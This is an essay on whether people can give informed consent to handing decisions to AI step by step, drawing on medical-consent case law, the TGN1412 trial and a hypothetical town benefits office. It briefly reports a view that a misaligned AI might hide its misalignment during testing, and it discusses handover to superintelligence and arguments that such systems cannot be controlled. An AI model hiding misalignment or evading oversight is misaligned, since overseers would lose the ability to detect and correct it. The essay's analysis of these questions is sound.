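# Informed consent to AI delegation whose end cannot be foreseen

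## What is being consented to when people hand decisions to AI step by step?

Informed consent is permission that a person gives freely and with an adequate understanding of what it covers. Over the twentieth century it became the central requirement of medical ethics, replacing an older practice in which doctors decided and patients trusted them. Informed consent is harder to apply to AI delegation, which means letting an AI system make or carry out decisions that people used to make. A patient usually agrees to one operation, but companies, agencies and governments mostly delegate in steps, and at the first step nobody can describe where the last one will leave them. The sequence of steps is a delegation path, and the situation it leads to is the endpoint. One possible endpoint is handover, which is delegation so extensive that AI rather than people sets the direction of an institution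 or a society.

### The dispute over handover

In late 2026, people at the leading AI companies argued publicly about whether a handover of control to AI was coming and whether anyone should want it. In October, Dean Ball, an executive at OpenAI, attacked a "silent consensus" in the industry that it is inevitable, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). The writer Ruxandra Teslo raised the question of consent in November in *Handing over humanity* (2026). She had just moved to San Francisco, where many people regarded giving up control to a benevolent AI as one of the better possible outcomes. A man building such systems at a large company told her that he would not choose this, but that once superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly every kind of thinking) existed, he saw no alternative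 for humanity.

Teslo found it hard to see how handover to AI would involve "the consent of most of humanity". Her objection applies even if the AI turns out to be benevolent. She quotes a defence of handover by the blogger Scott Alexander, who would let an AI choose humanity's direction once "we" had determined "to our own satisfaction" that it was fully aligned, meaning that it had the goals people wanted it to have. This condition leaves open whose satisfaction would count.

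*Scoop*, an Axios article by Madison Mills (2026), describes a consensus among some employees of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, that humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems and in many cases should. Her sources were unnamed people familiar with internal discussions, so the article is decent evidence that some employees hold this view but weak evidence of how many do. Proponents argue by analogy with self-driving cars, saying that people should drive less once statistics show that the machine drives more safely. Similarly, they argue, once AI cures diseases and prevents disasters better than any person, refusing to let it decide becomes irrational and perhaps unethical.

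Rival executives objected. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he wanted people to have "agency over the future". He also called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", as Castro reported in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026).

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on the day the Axios article appeared. He wrote that he did not believe people should surrender their free will to AI, and that it was "absurd" to suggest he did. He said AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes. He compared the case for rule by AI with the old case for autocracy. A central authority may well decide more efficiently, he argued, but that does not justify giving up self-determination. He also complained that the article had blurred the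 difference between AI governing society and AI completing a particular task from beginning to end, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. Amodei rejects the first and expects large benefits from the second, though he would slow or stop automation in some cases, such as when AI helps to build the next generation of AI without adequate human supervision. Axios stood by its report.

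Commentators disagree about whether to believe Amodei's denial. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, found it consistent with everything else Amodei had said in public. Connor Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thought it reasonable to infer support for handover from Amodei's own writing and from more explicit statements by other leaders at Anthropic. For the question of consent, Amodei's sincerity probably matters less than Mowshowitz's argument that the companies know handover is unwanted but have no better plan, and that the only alternative he knows of that is not at least as doomed is not to build superintelligence. If he is right, a company can honestly reject an endpoint while moving towards it, and a chief executive's account of what he wants would tell the public little about what it was accepting.

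### What "AI 2040" would hand over, and when

Discussions of handing decisions to AI are usually abstract, so it is hard to say what people would be agreeing to. The most concrete proposal is *AI 2040*, a year-by-year scenario that the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published in July 2026 as a recommendation, not a prediction. The fullest short account of its handover is Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). Alexander contributed some of the scenario's text, but the post is his own reading and does not have the group's endorsement.

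The plan starts with a deal between the United States and China. Both countries trace nearly all AI chips, move them into data centres that the other side can inspect, and from the early 2030s raise a shared ceiling on AI capabilities at the same pace. In the mid-2030s they pause at systems about as capable as the best human experts. Vast numbers of these systems then work on alignment, under guard, while people check what they produce.

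Around 2040, if everyone is very certain that the AIs are fully aligned, governments hand them what Alexander calls the "sovereignty layer", while people keep the "policy layer". An American president or a Chinese leader would still make day-to-day decisions, but an AI system would control the nuclear missiles and would refuse an order to launch them as part of a coup. Governments make the transfer because the plan assumes that by then the remaining dangers (a collapse of the deal, secret cheating, nuclear war) come from people. The AIs would also have a large say over what happens next. In the scenario they begin the climb to superintelligence soon after the handover, but Alexander writes that if they wanted until 2100 to be sure it was safe, people should give them that time.

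Officials could tell voters beforehand that, from a given year, AI will hold a veto over certain catastrophic acts while elected leaders go on setting taxes. This change has a start date and a limit, and few delegation paths offer so clear a moment to ask for consent.

By then, though, people have already delegated a great deal to AI. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarizing an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the scenario's authors, report that only 8% of Americans still have jobs by 2036–37. Voters and politicians in the scenario rely on AI forecasters to judge which policies will work, and Alexander says the authors hope that trustworthy AIs will be able to argue convincingly for the policies they recommend. An electorate deciding on the handover would therefore get much of its advice from the kind of systems it was about to empower. Alexander also thinks that different countries'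 AIs may settle conflicts between their values by "incomprehensible economic bargaining among themselves". Voters could approve of that procedure without being able to understand much of the resulting bargain.

Kokotajlo lists reversibility among the plan's four principles, by which he means that if the deal breaks down, the parties destroy the data centres built since it began, so that a renewed race does not start with far more computing power than the old one had. The plan also lets the pause continue indefinitely while alignment remains unsolved. Both provisions protect people before the transfer, but neither addresses how to take the missiles back from an AI that already controls them.

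### What consent does

Consent makes permissible an act that would otherwise wrong someone. A surgeon who cuts into an unwilling patient commits an assault, but the same incision is treatment if the patient has agreed to it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, one person consents to another's doing something to her under a certain description of what the other will do. That description limits what she has permitted. If a surgeon takes advantage of the anaesthetic to try an experimental procedure, the patient's agreement to the operation she knew about does not excuse him. The set of actions that an act of consent permits is called its scope, and most of the difficulty with delegation paths concerns scope.

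A good result does not substitute for permission. Doctors may not carry out a substantial intervention on a capable adult who has refused it, even when they are right that it would help her, unless third parties are in severe danger. The argument from self-driving cars does not address permission, because accident statistics can show that a machine decides better than people do but not that anyone has given it the decision. Plato treated the medical and political cases alike in a passage that the encyclopedia entry quotes, saying that the sick man must go to the physician and whoever wants to be governed must go "to him who is able to govern". Modern medicine has abandoned the medical half of this view by giving non-expert patients a veto over their doctors, and Amodei rejects the political half when he likens rule by AI to autocracy.

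The medical model applies only up to a point, because people do not have a veto over everything that affects them, even when it affects them badly. A patient who needs a liver cannot refuse to wait in line for one, and a town might say that residents likewise have no veto over how it processes paperwork. That reply may succeed against an individual resident. But somebody, perhaps the council or the voters, still has to authorise the change, and we can also ask whether their authorisation was valid.

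Writers on medical ethics commonly set five conditions for valid consent. The person must be competent to make this kind of decision, and the other party must disclose what bears on it. The person must also understand what was disclosed, which is a separate condition because disclosure can fail to produce understanding. A doctor who explains a crucial risk well but finds that the patient has misunderstood it ought to try again. The decision must be voluntary, meaning free from coercion and other controlling interference. Finally, the person must give authorisation, for example by signing a form or saying yes.

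People easily overlook the fifth condition when they talk about technology. Expecting something, or giving up hope of stopping it, is not the same as authorising it. The man who told Teslo that he could see no other option was making a forecast, which would not be consent even if everybody in San Francisco shared it.

### A benefits office in five steps

The problem is more ordinary than examples involving nuclear missiles and superintelligence suggest. Suppose a town office decides who receives housing and disability payments. It has a backlog and a tight budget, so it brings in an AI system and hands decisions over to it in five steps over several years.

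1. The AI system drafts decisions, and a caseworker reads each draft before signing or changing it.
2. The system decides routine claims, and staff check a sample.
3. The system decides all claims, and staff hear appeals.
4. The system rewrites the eligibility rules, within a budget that the town council sets.
5. The system chooses its successor, and the staff who could do the work have gone.

The town can reach the fifth step without anyone wanting it. The office takes the second step because caseworkers were changing very few of the drafts, and the third because the sample checks went well. By the fourth, the system is the best source on how the rules work in practice. The fifth results partly from a purchasing decision and partly from staff retiring. The town is then locked in, because reversing the delegation would be too expensive or disruptive to bear. Keeping the office open on paper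 would not prevent this. A comment on the LessWrong essay *three thoughts on civilisational handoff* similarly argues that whole societies must preserve human decision-making institutions if people are ever to take decisions back, but that this is probably insufficient because the larger risk is atrophy.

In "AI 2040", governments transfer the highest powers on a known occasion and keep the daily business of policy. The benefits office instead gives up the daily business first and the rules later. There is no occasion that anyone would call a handover, so residents could live through all five steps without hearing the change described that way.

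Amodei's distinction between governing and completing a task helps with some of these steps. The first step is plainly a task, and the fourth is plainly governing, since councils exist to write the rules on who gets public money. The third is harder to classify. Deciding a whole disability claim is a task with a clear start and finish, much like writing a piece of software, but it is also an exercise of public power over someone who may depend on the answer for food. Amodei's own statements point in different directions on such a case. Mills quotes him as wanting to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI, and also as saying that in many cases people will want to stay in charge even if they decide worse. A resident would also need to know whether a long run of well-chosen tasks has added up to governing, and the office can't use the distinction to determine this because it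 applies only to single decisions.

### Three ways of not knowing

What the office could tell residents changes from step to step, because the kind of ignorance changes.

At the first step the town faces a known risk, because residents can learn what can go wrong and roughly how often. Suppose the office tests the system on 1,000 past claims and finds errors in 30 drafts. It can then tell residents that about 3 drafts in 100 contain an error before a caseworker reviews them.

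Now suppose that at the second step the government introduces a new kind of payment. The system may make familiar errors, such as paying someone who does not qualify, refusing someone who does, or getting the amount wrong. But there are no past claims to count, so nobody knows how often these errors will happen. This is uncertainty in the ordinary sense, where people can list the outcomes but cannot put reliable probabilities on them. The office can still disclose the list and say that it has no figures for how often each error will happen.

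By the fourth and fifth steps, nobody can even list the rules that the system, or a successor it selects, might produce in ten years' time. Residents would also disagree about how to judge those rules. If a revision moved money from single adults to families with children, one neighbour might think it overdue and another might think it cruel. This is deep uncertainty, in which people do not know, or cannot agree on, the possible outcomes, their probabilities or how to value them. The dispute over handover is similar, since people in the same industry consider roughly the same endpoint and some call it one of the better outcomes while others call it a terrible idea.

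Putting a number on deep uncertainty does not turn it into a known risk. Kokotajlo gives about a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if the world follows his plan, and he and his co-authors give something like the plan a 5–20% chance of happening. These figures usefully show how worried well-informed people are, but they do not come from counting past cases, as the office's 3 in 100 does. A resident who hears "3 in 100" and "15%" in the same tone of voice is therefore hearing two very different kinds of claim. No such count is available for AI catastrophe, perhaps because, as Kokotajlo thinks, a capable, misaligned system might hide its misalignment until hiding it no longer served it, so the failures that matter most would not show up in testing.

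### What the resident agreed to

Suppose a resident claims housing benefit in the first year. The office writes to tell her that an AI system will draft a decision on her claim, that a caseworker will read the draft, and that she may ask for the old procedure instead. She signs her agreement. All five conditions seem to hold, and the risk here is known.

If her consent extends only to what was described to her, it covers only the first step. She agreed to a process that included a caseworker, and the second step removes the caseworker from her claim. She may well not mind, but her signature isn't evidence either way, so the office would be guessing.

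If the office had instead asked her to accept "the use of AI in processing claims", her consent would arguably cover the second and third steps, but not the fourth, because writing the rules is not processing claims under them. If it had asked her to accept "the modernisation of the service", all five steps would fit. Broader wording permits more while giving her less idea of what she is accepting, and the party that wants the permission chooses the wording. So the scope of her consent cannot simply be everything the words could cover. It has to bear some relation to what she could have understood by them on the day she signed.

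Even a carefully worded description of the arrangement can become inaccurate as practice changes. Caseworkers who find that the drafts are nearly always right will start to read them faster. If each caseworker eventually signs forty an hour, the system is effectively deciding claims, and the town has reached something like the second step without deciding to take it. No one has explicitly broken a promise, but the resident agreed to have a person read her case, and that no longer happens.

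Her signature may also be weak evidence of consent. If the old procedure takes five months and her rent is due on Friday, she has little choice but to accept the new one, even though nobody has threatened her. More realistically, the office would send no letter and collect no signature, and would only post a new notice on its website. The fifth condition would then fail before the question of scope came up. People who first claim in the sixth year, after the last caseworker has left, will have agreed to none of the steps.

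She may have foreseen the later steps, but that does not mean she consented to them. Someone might object that everyone knows offices extend systems that work, so in accepting the first step she accepted the likelihood of the rest. But a householder who gives a neighbour a key to water the plants may foresee that he will look through the post, and he still has no permission to do so.

Her agreement to the first step affects the fifth by making it harder to refuse. In the first year, handling a resident's refusal takes a caseworker a few minutes. With each step that goes smoothly, the office keeps fewer people who can decide a claim by hand, so a refusal becomes slower and more expensive to honour. By the fifth step, nobody is left to take her file. She never permitted this, but her agreement in the first year, along with everyone else's, helped bring it about.

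## What does medical informed consent require, and how does it deal with unknown risks?

Patients have sometimes agreed to one procedure and received another. In January 1908, Mary Schloendorff entered the New York Hospital with a stomach complaint. Her doctors found a lump and told her they could not identify it without examining her under ether. By her account, she agreed to the examination but told a doctor, a nurse and the man who gave her the gas that there must be no operation. A surgeon removed a tumour while she was unconscious. She later developed gangrene and lost some of her fingers.

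In *Schloendorff v Society of N.Y. Hosp* (1914), Judge Benjamin Cardozo of the New York Court of Appeals wrote that every competent adult has the right to decide "what shall be done with his own body". He made an exception only for emergencies in which the patient is unconscious and the operation cannot wait. Schloendorff's consent covered only the examination under ether, even though the preparations for an examination and an operation were much alike.

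She lost the case even though the court had to assume that her story, which her doctors disputed, was true. It held that the hospital was not liable because the doctors and nurses were not its servants, and it had only procured their services. New York's highest court abandoned that doctrine in 1957, but the facts are still instructive. The nurse was following orders, the anaesthetist only gave the gas, and the administrators believed in good faith that the surgeon's order was proper. A town office that buys an AI system could describe its own staff in much the same way.

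Cardozo did not need to ask how much a patient must know, because Schloendorff had refused outright. *The Nuremberg Code*, which came out of the trial of Nazi doctors in 1947, requires researchers to tell the subject of a medical experiment its nature, duration, purpose and methods, its possible effects on his health, and all hazards "reasonably to be expected". That phrase leaves out hazards nobody expects. For those, the subject has to rely on other parts of the Code, most of which bind researchers whatever he has agreed to. Researchers must also base the experiment on earlier animal studies, prepare for "even remote possibilities" of injury, and stop if they come to believe someone is likely to be hurt. Whoever runs the experiment is personally responsible for the quality of the consent and may not delegate that duty.

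### From what doctors say to what patients need

Most American courts that considered disclosure before the 1970s asked what doctors customarily told their patients. A patient could win only by showing that his doctor had said less than other doctors would have.

The D.C. Circuit rejected that rule in *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972). In 1959 a neurosurgeon, William Spence, operated on the spine of Jerry Canterbury, a nineteen-year-old with pain between his shoulder blades, without mentioning any risk of paralysis. When Canterbury's mother asked whether the operation was serious, Spence answered that it was no more serious than any other. A day after the surgery Canterbury fell from his hospital bed, and within hours he could not move his legs. He still needed crutches when the case came to trial nine years later. Spence testified that paralysis could be expected in about 1% of these operations.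 He thought it was bad practice to tell patients this because they might refuse surgery they needed.

The judges doubted that doctors had a custom about disclosure. A witness who described one might only be giving his own opinion, and a habit of saying nothing could be mistaken for a professional standard. More fundamentally, a rule based on custom let doctors decide how much patients would know, when the purpose of disclosure was to let patients decide about treatment. The court therefore based the duty on the patient's needs. A risk is material, and the doctor must disclose it, if a reasonable person in what the doctor knows or should know to be the patient's situation would probably consider it significant in deciding about the treatment. The court did not decide whether Spence was at fault and sent the case back for a new trial.

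British courts reached this position later. Under a 1985 House of Lords decision, a doctor who did not mention a risk was normally not liable if a responsible body of doctors would not have mentioned it either, although a patient who asked directly was entitled to a truthful answer. The UK Supreme Court abandoned this approach in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Nadine Montgomery, a small woman with diabetes, was expecting her first baby in 1999. Diabetic mothers faced a 9–10% risk that the baby's shoulders would stick during a vaginal birth. Her obstetrician did not mention this, because she thought the chance of serious injury was very small and believed that most women who heard of the risk would ask for a caesarean. The baby's shoulders did stick, his oxygen supply failed, and he has cerebral palsy.

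The Scottish courts had found for the health board, partly because Montgomery had expressed worry about the baby's size without asking about specific risks. The Supreme Court called this a reversal of logic, since the patients who know least about the risks are the least able to ask and most need to be told. It adopted a test close to the American one and added a rule from Australian law that a risk is also material if the doctor should know that this particular patient would care about it, even if most would not. Doctors must also discuss reasonable alternatives, in terms the patient can follow. They do not meet this duty by bombarding her with technical information and collecting a signature.

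The two sets of judges also looked at different risks. The Scottish courts had concentrated on grave injury to the baby, and the chance of cerebral palsy or death from a trapped cord was below 0.1%. The Supreme Court concentrated on the 9–10% chance of the emergency itself, which could be traumatic and dangerous for the mother even if the baby was unhurt. Whoever chooses how to describe a risk therefore has considerable influence over whether it seems worth mentioning. The court added that materiality "cannot be reduced to percentages", because it depends on how the harm would affect the patient's life and what alternatives she has. By that standard, the benefits office has not done enough when it tells residents that 3 drafts in 100 contain an error, because a wrong refusal would harm a claimant whose rent is due on Friday more than one with savings.

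Both doctors defended their silence by saying that patients who knew of the risk might refuse what was good for them. Both courts allow doctors to withhold information if hearing it would seriously damage the patient's health, but not if it would merely lead her to a choice the doctor dislikes. In *Montgomery*, the obstetrician's explanation counted against her because it showed she knew the risk mattered to patients. Similarly, an office that kept quiet about the later steps because residents would object would be showing that it knew those steps mattered to them.

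These cases help much less with risks that nobody has identified. The American judges said they would assess a doctor's disclosure "on the basis of foresight, not hindsight", so a doctor does not breach the duty by failing to mention a side effect that nobody has discovered yet. Even for known risks, a patient wins damages only if the undisclosed risk occurs and disclosure would have changed the patient's decision.

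Ignorance can itself be material, though, because a reasonable patient would probably want to know that her doctor had no good evidence for a treatment. In *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine*, Spector-Bagdady and London (2025) cite a similar point by the legal scholar Cohen, that the legal duty to disclose the use of medical AI is likely to be strongest when the doctor lacks good grounds for believing that the AI's recommendation is correct.

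### Warning people about the unforeseeable

Medical research deals with unknown risks more openly, because researchers run studies to find out what they do not know. The main American rules on research with human subjects, called the Common Rule, set out consent requirements in *45 CFR § 46.116* (2019). Investigators must give people the information that a reasonable person would want, including a description of "reasonably foreseeable" risks. Regulators added the reasonable-person standard when they revised the rule, according to a guide from Clark University. Where appropriate, investigators must also state that a procedure may involve "currently unforeseeable" risks and that they will share significant new findings that may affect a person's willingness to continue.

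Consent under the regulation may therefore need renewing. The FDA's *Informed Consent Information Sheet* likewise describes a process that often continues after the form is signed, with more information and more chances to ask questions. The 2024 revision of the Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's code for medical research, similarly requires researchers to monitor risks continuously and to tell participants that they may withdraw at any time without reprisal.

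A warning about unforeseeable risks is honest but gives people little information. They learn that the list of risks is incomplete, but not how many risks are missing or how bad those might be. An investigator could truthfully put the warning on any form. The benefits office could also put it in the letter for every step, and residents would not learn how much more uncertain the fifth step is than the first.

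The promise to report new findings is worth more, but to keep it, somebody has to look for harms, recognise them, and tell people while they can still act on the news. *Pharmacovigilance and bioethics* (Alvaro, Müller and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of aspirin, which chemists first synthesised in 1897. It took 39 years for anyone to realise that it could cause stomach bleeding, and another 20 for the public to find out. The paper also warns against reporting too early, since inconclusive evidence of a risk can frighten patients into giving up drugs that are keeping them alive.

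Under the Common Rule, a review board may waive consent altogether for research on public benefit programmes, including research on how people obtain benefits and on possible changes to those procedures. State or local officials must run or approve the project, and the board must find that the research could not practicably be done without the waiver. So an American town that studied the AI system in its benefits office as formal research might not have to ask claimants for consent. If the town simply installed the system, the rule probably wouldn't apply, because it governs research.

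### The TGN1412 trial

A 2006 drug trial near London shows how much depends on the arrangements around the consent form. The drug, TGN1412, was an antibody that activates the immune system's T cells. TeGenero, a small German company, hoped it would treat leukaemia and diseases such as rheumatoid arthritis. Parexel, a contract research firm, ran the trial at Northwick Park Hospital, and nobody had received the drug before. Wood and Darbyshire write in *Injury to Research Volunteers* that eight healthy young men entered the trial on 13 March, six to receive the drug and two a placebo. The six were in agony within 90 minutes, according to NIBSC, Britain's standards institute for biological medicines, and went on to suffer multiple organ failure. All survived, but *The Northwick Park tragedy* reports that some had serious lasting damage.

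*UK clinical trial disaster* quotes an online recruitment advertisement that promised volunteers time to relax with digital television, a pool table and free internet access. The consent form was 13 pages long. A campaign group, the Alliance for Human Research Protection (2006), obtained the page on side effects, which began with the assurance that "no significant side effects have been seen in animal studies". The page described anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, as unlikely but possible with any new drug, cosmetic or restaurant meal, and mentioned peanuts and shellfish.

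BioEdge's *Consent form for drug trial disaster flawed, say critics* reports that medical ethicists who reviewed the form harshly criticized it for not presenting TGN1412 as a novel drug that could harm the immune system. The form also threatened volunteers with the loss of their £2,000 payment if they withdrew early. Under the American rule, subjects must be free to leave without losing benefits to which they are otherwise entitled. A trial payment may not count as such a benefit, but the threat still gave the men a reason to stay that was unrelated to their safety.

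Accounts differ on whether the volunteers could have been warned. Michael Goodyear, one of the ethicists, said that the risks were well known and missing from the form. The British medicines regulator's interim report instead attributed the reaction to an "unpredicted biological action of the drug in humans", as the law firm Leigh Day recounts. Later laboratory work gives the regulator some support. Outsourcing-Pharma's *Northwick trial tragedy* (2007) reports that when NIBSC scientists tested the drug on blood after the disaster, they did not get the violent release of immune signals they were looking for. The same test would probably have been reassuring if it had been run before the trial.

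The two views are compatible if they concern different things. Perhaps nobody could have told the men that their organs would fail that day. But the company knew that the drug acted on the immune system and that no human had taken it, and it could have said plainly that good results in animals might not carry over to people. Instead, the peanut comparison made a new and poorly understood danger sound familiar.

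The official response went well beyond the wording of the form. *Further lessons from the TGN1412 tragedy* recounts that the BMJ and other journals wanted an inquiry independent of the regulator that had approved the trial. The government appointed an expert group under Professor Gordon Duff, whose report, dated 7 December 2006 by the Royal Statistical Society (2007), made 22 recommendations on the design of clinical trials. Grace Williams, in a study of how Britain oversees its research ethics committees, also blames the review system. She argues that with better guidance and access to independent scientific expertise, the local committee might not have approved the protocol as submitted.

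The timing of the doses probably affected the men more than anything written on the consent form. One participant, in his account, asked why staff kept giving the drug after the first volunteers had begun to react. The reaction appeared within 90 minutes, so injecting one man and waiting until the afternoon would probably have limited the injuries to him. The researchers would only have needed to accept that something might go wrong, without predicting what. A right to withdraw could not have limited the injuries in this way, because a volunteer cannot undo an injection he has already had.

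TeGenero filed for insolvency that July, saying the trial had made it impossible to attract investment. Participants who are promised care or compensation for unforeseen harm will get it only if someone is still able to provide it.

### How much participants understand

Alvaro and colleagues describe a study of cancer patients in clinical trials, 90% of whom were satisfied with the information in the consent form. Yet about three-quarters did not understand that the treatment was experimental and had not been proven safe or effective, and about a quarter did not realise that the main aim was to help future patients rather than themselves. This was a single study of seriously ill people with strong reasons to hope, so the figures may not apply to healthy volunteers or people claiming housing benefit. They do suggest that an office should not assume residents understand what they are agreeing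 to just because they are satisfied with the information they received.

Some parts of a trial are harder to understand than others. A randomised trial, in which chance decides who receives which treatment, is justified only if doctors do not know which treatment is better. *Ethical guideposts to clinical trials in oncology* (Bernstein, 2006) observes that most patients find this difficult and even researchers understand it inconsistently. In early cancer trials, participants have tended to understand the risks, the benefits and the right to withdraw less well than other aspects of the trial. Understanding is also poorer among older patients and those with less schooling, and a benefits office will have many claimants from both groups.

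Guidelines tell researchers to make sure that participants have understood, but Alvaro and colleagues note that the guidelines suggest no way of checking. Bernstein, a neurosurgeon, suspects that the deciding factor for many patients is trust in the investigator.

If consent always required real understanding, much medical research would lack valid consent. Some philosophers avoid this conclusion by requiring less of the patient. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a view on which people are owed only the opportunity to choose well. Someone who is treated fairly and given a simple explanation has had that opportunity, even if she fails to understand because she does not try. This seems right for a patient who ignores a clear leaflet, and it could also cover a resident who throws away the office's first letter unread. It cannot cover the fifth step, because nobody is able to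 write an explanation of that step.

### What medicine puts around the signature

Patients and volunteers regularly consent to things whose effects they understand poorly and their doctors understand incompletely. This is tolerable largely because consent is not their only protection. Spector-Bagdady and London argue this about AI in hospitals. A patient can sensibly choose whether to talk to a mental-health chatbot before an appointment, but typically neither she nor her doctor can opt out of software that scans hospital records for signs of sepsis. They argue that in both cases the hospital must first have sufficient evidence that the tool is safe, effective and fair, and that no consent form can make up for a lack of evidence.

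When medicine works properly, it supports a patient's consent in six ways. The patient agrees to a bounded procedure, such as an examination under ether or a course of injections. Researchers have prior evidence, at first from animals and later from small human trials. An ethics committee independent of the research team reviews the plan. Doctors owe the patient a professional duty of care, which the judges in *Canterbury* thought more demanding than the obligations between parties to a bargain. Trials have stopping rules, and Bernstein recommends an independent monitoring committee that can halt a trial. He had seen the need for one in an early trial of radioactive implants for brain tumours, where two patients had devastating strokes that nobody had anticipated. Finally, the patient has a right to leave.

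The benefits office starts with some of these supports and loses most of them along the way.

| Support | Step 1: drafts | Step 2: routine claims | Step 3: all claims | Step 4: rules | Step 5: successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded procedure | Present | Present if "routine" has a fixed meaning | Weak: every claim is included | Only the budget | Missing |
| Prior evidence | Test on 1,000 past claims | Missing for the new payment | Mostly from routine claims | Missing | Missing |
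| Independent review | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| Duty of care | A caseworker reads each claim | Sampled claims only | Appeals only | Missing | Missing |
| Stopping rule | A caseworker can reject a draft | Sample checks, with no threshold for stopping | Appeals, with no threshold for stopping | Overspending only | Missing |
| Right to leave | Present, but slow | Slower | Slower still | Missing | Missing |

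Independent review is missing at every step because nobody in the example thought to arrange it, and it is among the easiest safeguards to add. The town could ask an outside auditor to examine the system before each step, publish the findings, and give the auditor the power to refuse to let the step go ahead.

The evidence at the third step is weaker than it looks. The office moved on because its sample checks had gone well, but those checks covered routine claims. A system that rarely errs on a simple rent claim may do badly on a claim from a disabled person whose condition comes and goes. Medical researchers face the same problem when they move from testing a drug on healthy young men to giving it to sick old men, so they run further trials in between.

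Caseworkers are also an imperfect substitute for doctors. A caseworker who reads a file carefully can catch a mistake that would leave someone hungry, and she may feel strongly that she ought to. But her office has a tight budget, and part of her job is to refuse people. So even at the first step, the resident has weaker support of this kind than a patient does.

At the third step, the office relies on appeals to reveal mistakes. This repeats the error that the UK Supreme Court criticised in *Montgomery*, because a claimant who does not know that the system has misread her file has no reason to appeal. The appeal figures will therefore omit people who do not know they were wronged. At the fourth step, the council's budget is an even worse way to detect mistakes. Overspending would reveal a new rule that paid too many people, but a rule that wrongly refused thousands would save money and look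 like a success.

Medicine and the benefits office also take risks in opposite orders. Drug researchers expose a few closely watched volunteers when they know least, and give the drug to more people as they learn more. The office starts with the step it understands best, while a caseworker reads every draft. By the time it reaches the steps nobody can predict, the system's decisions apply to everyone in the town, and most of the people who might have noticed a problem have left.

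A determined town could fix much of this. It could define routine claims narrowly, test the system on difficult cases, set in advance the error rate at which staff would take the work back, and keep enough caseworkers to do so. Consent at the first three steps might then be about as sound as consent in a well-run trial. At the fourth step, the town could test each proposed rule on past claims before adopting it, and let the council reject it.

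The fifth step is harder to repair because what residents would be agreeing to does not yet exist. Medicine has similar cases, such as treatments that change patients in ways they cannot judge beforehand and biobanks that ask donors to permit studies nobody has designed. But a biobank donor gives up only a sample and some information, and can expect people to keep running the biobank. At the fifth step, an auditor would have no successor to test, and no staff would remain to carry out the old procedure if a claimant wanted to return to it.

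## Can anyone consent to what nobody can foresee?

Nobody can tell the residents in the benefits-office example what the fifth step will bring, because the successor that the AI system will choose does not exist yet. Some writers think that ignorance of this kind makes informed consent impossible. Applied to a delegation path, their argument runs as follows:

1. Consent is valid only if the person who gives it understands what she is permitting.
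2. When people have to decide whether to accept an open-ended delegation path, nobody can know its endpoint.
3. So nobody who consents to the endpoint understands what she is permitting.
4. So her consent to the endpoint is void.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, but it concerns only the endpoint. A resident who agreed in the first year that an AI system would draft the decision on her case and a caseworker would read it still gave valid consent to that arrangement. Pistilli and Trevelin (2025), in *Can AI be Consentful?*, draw a broader conclusion from the example of an actor who records his voice for audiobooks. A model trained on the recordings could later imitate him endorsing a politician or giving financial advice, and since he cannot foresee all such uses, they think informed consent breaks down. It seems more natural to say that his consent to the audiobooks was valid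 but did not cover the later uses. Unforeseeable uses are a problem for consent only when someone claims that his signature permits them.

Pistilli and Trevelin make a stronger case about systems that change. They argue that even well-informed consent loses force as developers retrain a model and it becomes less like the one the person heard about. Some medical systems would keep learning after hospitals installed them. *Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems* (2025) points out that a patient who returns to the same clinic may then get noticeably different treatment. The system may have picked up a bias since her first visit, or lost an old skill while learning a new one, and its manufacturer may be unable to tell her the risks of the current version.

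Hospitals could remove much of this ignorance by freezing the system and testing each new version before it treats anyone. The town could likewise forbid its system to install a successor until an auditor has examined it. The impossibility argument requires ignorance that nobody can remove in advance by any means, and superintelligence is the most likely source of such ignorance.

### What people could know about a superintelligence

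Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, has long argued that people cannot understand or control very advanced AI. In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), he argues that for some decisions of an intelligent system, no explanation can be both completely accurate and comprehensible. In *Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette* (2023), an essay for the magazine Nautilus, he and the lawyer Tam Hunt write that to control a superintelligence, people would have to explain its choices, predict them, and verify both the explanations and the predictions. Knowing the system's final goals would not be enough to predict its actions, because anyone who could work out exactly how it would pursue those goals would have to be as intelligent as it is.

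Hunt and Yampolskiy conclude that control is impossible and that companies should pause. Their essay is not about consent, but it could support the second premise. If nobody can explain or predict what a superintelligence will do, officials who ask the public to accept its rule can tell them very little.

But consent requires less than control does. A patient can consent to surgery without being able to predict her surgeon's movements, and a beginner playing a chess grandmaster cannot predict the moves but knows he will lose. Doctors do not offer completely accurate predictions either, and volunteers can validly consent to take an experimental drug whose effects nobody fully knows. So if people had good grounds to expect a certain kind of result from a superintelligence, their inability to follow how it got there would not void their consent.

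Yampolskiy would deny that they have such grounds. In an interview transcribed by The Singju Post, he compares people to squirrels, which could not predict how humans would kill them all because they know nothing of guns or traps. The comparison gives good reason to expect surprising methods, but weaker reason to think the results would be incomprehensible, since an official can warn the public about extinction in plain words without knowing what would cause it.

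Conitzer, in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, gives a reason why the results might also be incomprehensible. He expects a superintelligence to have options that no human has thought of and that human concepts fit awkwardly at best. He cannot give an example because he is human himself, so he imagines that ants have made people serve them. In one of his stories, people have come to find killing anteaters deeply satisfying, so they breed anteaters on enormous farms and drop them beside ant colonies to spear them. The ants could not have foreseen this, and nobody can explain it to them afterwards because they cannot grasp what an anteater farm is.

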